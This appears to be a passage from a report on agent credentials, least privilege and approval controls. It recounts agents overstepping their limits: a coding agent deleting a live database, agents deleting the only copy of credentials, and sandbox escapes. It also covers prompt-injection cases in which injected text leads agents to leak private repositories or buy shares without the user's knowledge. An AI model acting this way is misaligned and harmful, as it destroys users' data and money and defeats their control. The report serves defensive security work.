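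The case also complicates premise 3. PocketOS knew it had the agent, since its founder, Jer Crane, was using it, but he hadn't realised how much the token permitted. A list of the credentials assigned to each agent would not have included this token, because nobody had assigned it. An agent can use any working credential it can read, so a key exposed only inside a company can still give an agent too much access.

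TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway asked for no confirmation before deleting a volume, and it stored the backups on the same volume as the data. A confirmation step or a separate backup would have prevented most of the harm without any change to the token. The story relies heavily on Crane's account and on the chatbot's explanation of what it did, which *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises readers to treat with skepticism. The same news item reports that the data was eventually recovered.

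How often agents exceed their limits probably depends partly on the model. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape sandboxes (environments meant to confine a program) in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

In *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, Mascellino (2026) reports a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates in which 65% of companies had seen an agent go beyond its intended scope. A much smaller share, 29.2%, reported a measurable impact, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *AI Agent Risks* (2026). Neither figure shows that a narrower credential would have prevented the action, since an agent can make a mistake within its permissions, such as emailing the wrong customer.

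An outsider can also cause the harm without taking a credential, through prompt injection, which is placing text in material an agent reads in order to change what the agent does. Ganesan describes a 2025 attack in which a malicious issue (a public comment reporting a problem) led a coding agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. One token covered every repository the user could reach. The attacker never held the token, but the agent's permissions determined how much damage was possible.

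OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, included this kind of problem in its December 2025 list for agents, under "Identity and Privilege Abuse". The entry covers attackers who exploit credentials an agent has inherited or stored, permissions delegated to it, or the trust between agents. Skverer (2025) explains in *The OWASP Agentic Top 10 Just Dropped* that the entry counts an agent's keys, tokens and sessions as part of its identity, and concludes that an agent is an "aggregation point" for non-human identities. OWASP's list supports Gour's view that the problem belongs among the main risks, but it doesn't measure how common the problem is. The list has a separate entry for misuse of legitimate tools, which Skverer illustrates with an agent that deletes a live database because it misunderstood an instruction to clean up.

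Credentials that are each narrow enough can be dangerous together. The assistant that moves meetings needs to read the calendar and text participants. An outsider could send a meeting invitation whose description tells the assistant to text the chief executive's schedule to an unknown number. If the assistant obeys, it uses one credential to read the schedule and another to send it, and neither permits more than the assistant's ordinary work requires.

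## Gour's remedy and its limits

Gour's remedy is a sequence that Astrix shortens to "discover, secure, deploy". He told Cyber Sentries that no single framework covers agent security yet, so he prefers to reason from first principles.

In Gour's first step, a company lists its agents and what each can reach. It also finds out which departments use agents, who leads the work and what the agents are for, which helps it decide what to fix first. In the second step, it identifies the risks on the list, sets rules and enforces them. One of his example rules lets agents read a resource but not manage it. In the third step, the company designs controls into new agents from the start, so that they don't add to the problems it has to fix.

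Gour also thinks controls should grow with an agent's privileges and its importance to the business, since giving every agent the strictest controls would be impractical. He sees companies start with agents for their own staff, where they accept more risk, and tighten controls once agents become part of what they sell. But PocketOS's agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it deleted live data. A company that set controls by assigned task would have given that agent some of the weakest, so controls have to reflect everything an agent can access.

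### When to start

Gour wants companies to adopt agents. If an employee brings in an unapproved agent platform, he would rather ask what she has built with it than ban it. He worries about unwatched early experiments partly because the people running them have had no security training, whereas companies spent years teaching their software developers about security. Writing policies and training people take time, so a company that waits until it feels the need will be late.

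There is a reasonable case for waiting. Many experiments come to nothing, and work on securing them is wasted. Nobody knows yet what a new agent needs, so permissions written in its first week will probably be wrong. If approval takes a month, employees may connect the agent through their own accounts without telling anyone. Detailed policies for the forgotten agents that Arrakis counted would have been a poor use of time, but those agents still had their credentials, which is an argument against waiting.

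Gour's own grading of controls settles most of the dispute. A trial agent needs an entry in a list, a named owner, a read-only credential and an expiry date, which all take little effort to set up. The expiry date ensures that the agent loses its access if the experiment is abandoned. Detailed policies can wait until people rely on the agent, unless the experiment can change live data, since it could then do as much damage on its first day as on any later one.

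The available controls also depend on who runs the platform. Gour thinks a well-built hosted service prevents some mistakes, such as running an MCP server with a known, unpatched flaw. But customers get only the controls the vendor supplies, and if one is missing, "you're stuck". A company that builds agents in its own cloud can add more controls, though it also takes on the maintenance. He says OpenAI and Anthropic offer compliance interfaces, but the industry has no standard for them. He expects vendors to charge extra for security features, as many do for single sign-on.

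### Three tokens for one agent

Least privilege is the rule that each identity gets only the access its task needs. Just-in-time access starts when the task needs it and ends soon afterwards. Suppose an agent reads a company's sales records every morning and writes a summary. The company could give it a permanent administrator token, a permanent read-only token, or a new read-only token each morning that expires after 15 minutes.

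| Token | What a thief could do | What a mistaken agent could do | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent administrator token | Copy, change or delete every record, and perhaps create new accounts | Change or delete records | Until someone revokes it |
| Permanent read-only token | Copy every record the token covers | Read the wrong records and summarise them | Until someone revokes it |
| Read-only token, 15 minutes a day | Copy every record the token covers, if quick enough | Read the wrong records and summarise them | At most 15 minutes per token |

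Moving from the first token to the second protects the company from both theft and error, because neither the thief nor the agent can now delete anything. The time limit mainly protects against theft, because an agent makes its mistakes while it is working, when the token is valid.

Fifteen minutes is about 1% of a day, but a 15-minute token doesn't cut the risk to 1%. Last week's token is useless to a thief who finds it in a log, but a thief who controls the agent's computer can take a new one every morning, and 15 minutes may be enough to copy the whole sales database.

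The company can narrow a token only as far as the sales service allows. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026), a guide from an identity vendor, describes a support agent that should issue small goodwill refunds. The billing service has only one permission for all changes, so the agent can also refund $10,000 or cancel a subscription. The guide recommends a separate check before each refund. If the agent's limit is $50 and it tries to refund $75, the check blocks the refund and sends the request to a person. The agent gets a short-lived token for the refund only if the refund passes the check or the person approves it.

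### What the MCP Secret Wrapper changes

Astrix's free tool, the MCP Secret Wrapper, deals with keys stored in readable files. Pkg Stats' *@astrixsecurity/mcp-secret-wrapper*, a copy of the tool's instructions, gives the example of a server that uses a GitHub token. The token in the laptop's settings file is replaced with its address in AWS Secrets Manager, Amazon's vault for secrets, and the command that started the server now starts the wrapper. The wrapper fetches the token from the vault, puts it in an environment variable and launches the server. Anyone who copies the settings file gets only an address, which is useless without access to the vault.

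Skverer acknowledges that the wrapper doesn't narrow a secret's permissions or shorten its lifetime. Gour said on Cyber Sentries that the wrapper fetches credentials "just in time", but this describes only the delivery, since the token is valid all day.

The laptop also needs access to the vault. The example settings name an Amazon login profile, so malicious software running under the employee's account could probably use the same profile to fetch the token. The company still gains one place to replace the token or cut off the laptop's access. Skverer suggests automatic rotation, which replaces the token on a schedule, although a server already running would keep the old token until it restarts.

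AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* documents a wrapper similar to Astrix's. The AWS wrapper keeps the secret only in the process it launches.

### Misusing access the agent needs

An agent with a perfectly narrow credential can still use it badly. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents harmless requests in about 7,500 runs and counted how often they did more than the user had authorised. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder that contained some rubbish and the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted both. An agent needs permission to delete files in a folder to tidy it, so a narrower credential would not easily have prevented the loss.

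The agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in the three products with permissive settings, depending on the product and model, and in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs in the fourth, which asks before continuing. Stating the limits of the request also reduced overstepping. In paired tests of Claude Code, the rate was zero when the prompt stated them and 17.1% when it didn't.

In *The role of intent in securing AI agents*, Itamar Apelblat, who runs Astrix's competitor Token Security, argues that identity controls establish who owns an agent and what it can access, but not whether a particular action should go ahead. He wants to tie permissions to intent. A company would write down each agent's purpose and limits, and the agent's permissions would become active only when they matched its declared purpose and the circumstances. For example, two agents might use the same cloud service, one to observe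 it and the other to change its settings.

This is compatible with Gour's view, since he also asks companies to look beyond permissions when he says "identity is behavior". The difficulty is turning a purpose into permissions. Ido Shlomo, Apelblat's co-founder, admits in Forcepoint's *AI Agents Aren't People. Don't Give Them the Keys with Ido Shlomo* that matching access to purpose is "very hard to do in scale".

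Shavit (2026) tried to automate this step in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*. Before the agent has seen any outside material, a language model reads the user's request and lists the tools the task should need, the order of the steps and any limits on the details. Ordinary code then checks each action against the list. In one test, a user asked who was coming to an event, and the event's description contained an attacker's instruction to send an email. The check blocked the email because sending email wasn't on the list.

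When Shavit applied the check to recorded attacks, the share that succeeded fell from 45.7% to 3.3%. But the recordings came from a 2024 model. In a small trial with a newer model, the agent ignored the attacker's instruction in all 20 runs, so the check had nothing to prevent.

The check would also have more trouble with the assistant that moves meetings and texts the participants, because texting would be on its list. To stop the assistant from texting the chief executive's schedule to a stranger, the list would have to restrict recipients. About 61% of the steps in Shavit's lists put no limits on such details.

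### What narrower permissions cost

Shavit's full check also flagged 40% of the harmless tasks. A simpler version lets the agent read the user's own data freely and drops the rules about order. It blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks and would send about another 17% for human review. With this version, 4.3% of attacks still reached a harmful step. These estimates assume that an agent never finds another route after a refusal and that reviewers always refuse a harmful request.

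A simpler defence interfered less with the agent's work. Before the agent starts, a language model chooses the tools that seem relevant, and the agent gets only those. In complete runs on the same tasks, this reduced successful attacks to 6.5%, and the agent finished 69.7% of harmless tasks, compared with 67.1% without the defence. Narrowing access therefore need not reduce how much work the agent completes, at least when the tasks are short and the tools are well described.

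Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, found a greater drawback in a simulated company with six departments and 15 possible permissions. Noyan weighted each permission by its danger and measured how much of the total each method removed. Limiting permissions by department removed 27.9%. Adding a small model that predicted what each task needed raised this to 84.4%, but 23% of tasks then lacked a permission they required. Noyan had set a limit of 10% for practical use, and no version met it. The 84.4% figure also overstates the method's success because it counts the removal of needed permissions as a success, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

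Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) made the broadest measurement of lost work in *Permission Denied*, running 12 coding agents on 89 tasks under increasingly strict rules. The strictest rules removed administrator rights, made most of the file system read-only and limited internet access to an approved list. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost of running the agents rose by 16% to 167%. The agents seldom gave up when a rule blocked them. In a close study of two tasks, nearly all the added cost came from building workarounds.

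But these rules were the same for every task, and they made seven of the tasks impossible. Excluding those seven, the losses ranged from 2.4 to 13.5 points. Least privilege as Gour describes it would have allowed what each task required, so it should cause smaller losses if the company can predict those requirements. Davidovich and colleagues didn't measure how much harm the rules prevented.

Predicting which permissions a task needs is easiest for repeated work such as the sales summary. *Aletheia* (2026) tests whether a coding agent needs a permission by running the same task with and without it and comparing the results. Wu and colleagues, who used a similar test on agent skills, report that their restrictions cut over-privileged actions by about 89% and left legitimate tasks working. A request that nobody has made before has no earlier runs to learn from.

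Developers can also change how an agent uses the access it has. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), labelling each tool with its privilege level made agents less likely to choose a powerful tool too soon. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model to avoid unnecessary authority. The share of test runs in which it used more authority than the task needed fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and it completed more tasks. They still recommend permission checks and sandboxes, since trained behaviour can fail and doesn't restrain someone who steals the agent's credentials.

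### Agents that delegate

A company may narrow one agent's access and then lose track of that access when the agent hands work to another. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested Claude Code and two similar coding tools and found that sub-agents inherit their parent's permissions, so a sub-agent that only has to read one file can do everything its parent can.

The usual reply is to use tokens whose permissions can only be reduced as they are passed on. Okta, another identity vendor, says that no major identity provider directly supports the special formats these tokens need, but that companies can get much of the same effect by exchanging an ordinary OAuth token for one with fewer permissions.

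This would not stop every attack that Okta lists. In a demonstration by the research group Unit 42, a financial assistant asked a research agent for market news. The research agent was malicious, and instructions hidden in its reply led the assistant to buy ten shares without telling the user. Restricting the research agent's token would have made no difference, because the assistant used its own permission to trade. To prevent the purchase, the company would have had to remove that permission for a task that only involved reading news, or require the user's approval for every trade.

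Access can also widen without a token transfer. Okta describes a flaw Johann Rehberger found that affects coding agents working on the same files. An attacker who hijacks one agent through prompt injection can use its permission to edit files to change another agent's MCP settings, which makes the second agent run the attacker's code.

### Asking a person

Human approval seems to answer many of these objections, but it can suffer from the same "consent fatigue" that Gour blamed for OAuth phishing in 2023. Tu and Tu report that Anthropic found users accepted about 93% of permission requests in Claude Code. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives more direct evidence that problems with user review contribute to incidents. They were a factor in 105 of 290 incident reports, and in 80 of them the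 user had switched on automatic approval.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested approval on 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve or reject every action allowed 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, including reading private messages and buying an airport lounge pass.

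Companies can reduce approval requests by confining an agent to a sandbox and letting it act freely inside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that this cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. Auth0 suggests asking only about actions above a threshold and showing the details, such as a $2,000 refund and the customer's name.

Yan's results suggest that reducing the number of requests is not enough. Another group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They saw about 11 requests instead of 18, but approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions that reached them. Yan's study can't show why, but people may have trusted a request more because their own rule had produced it. The group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "never" for only 16. The "never" rules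 blocked all 31 out-of-scope actions they covered.
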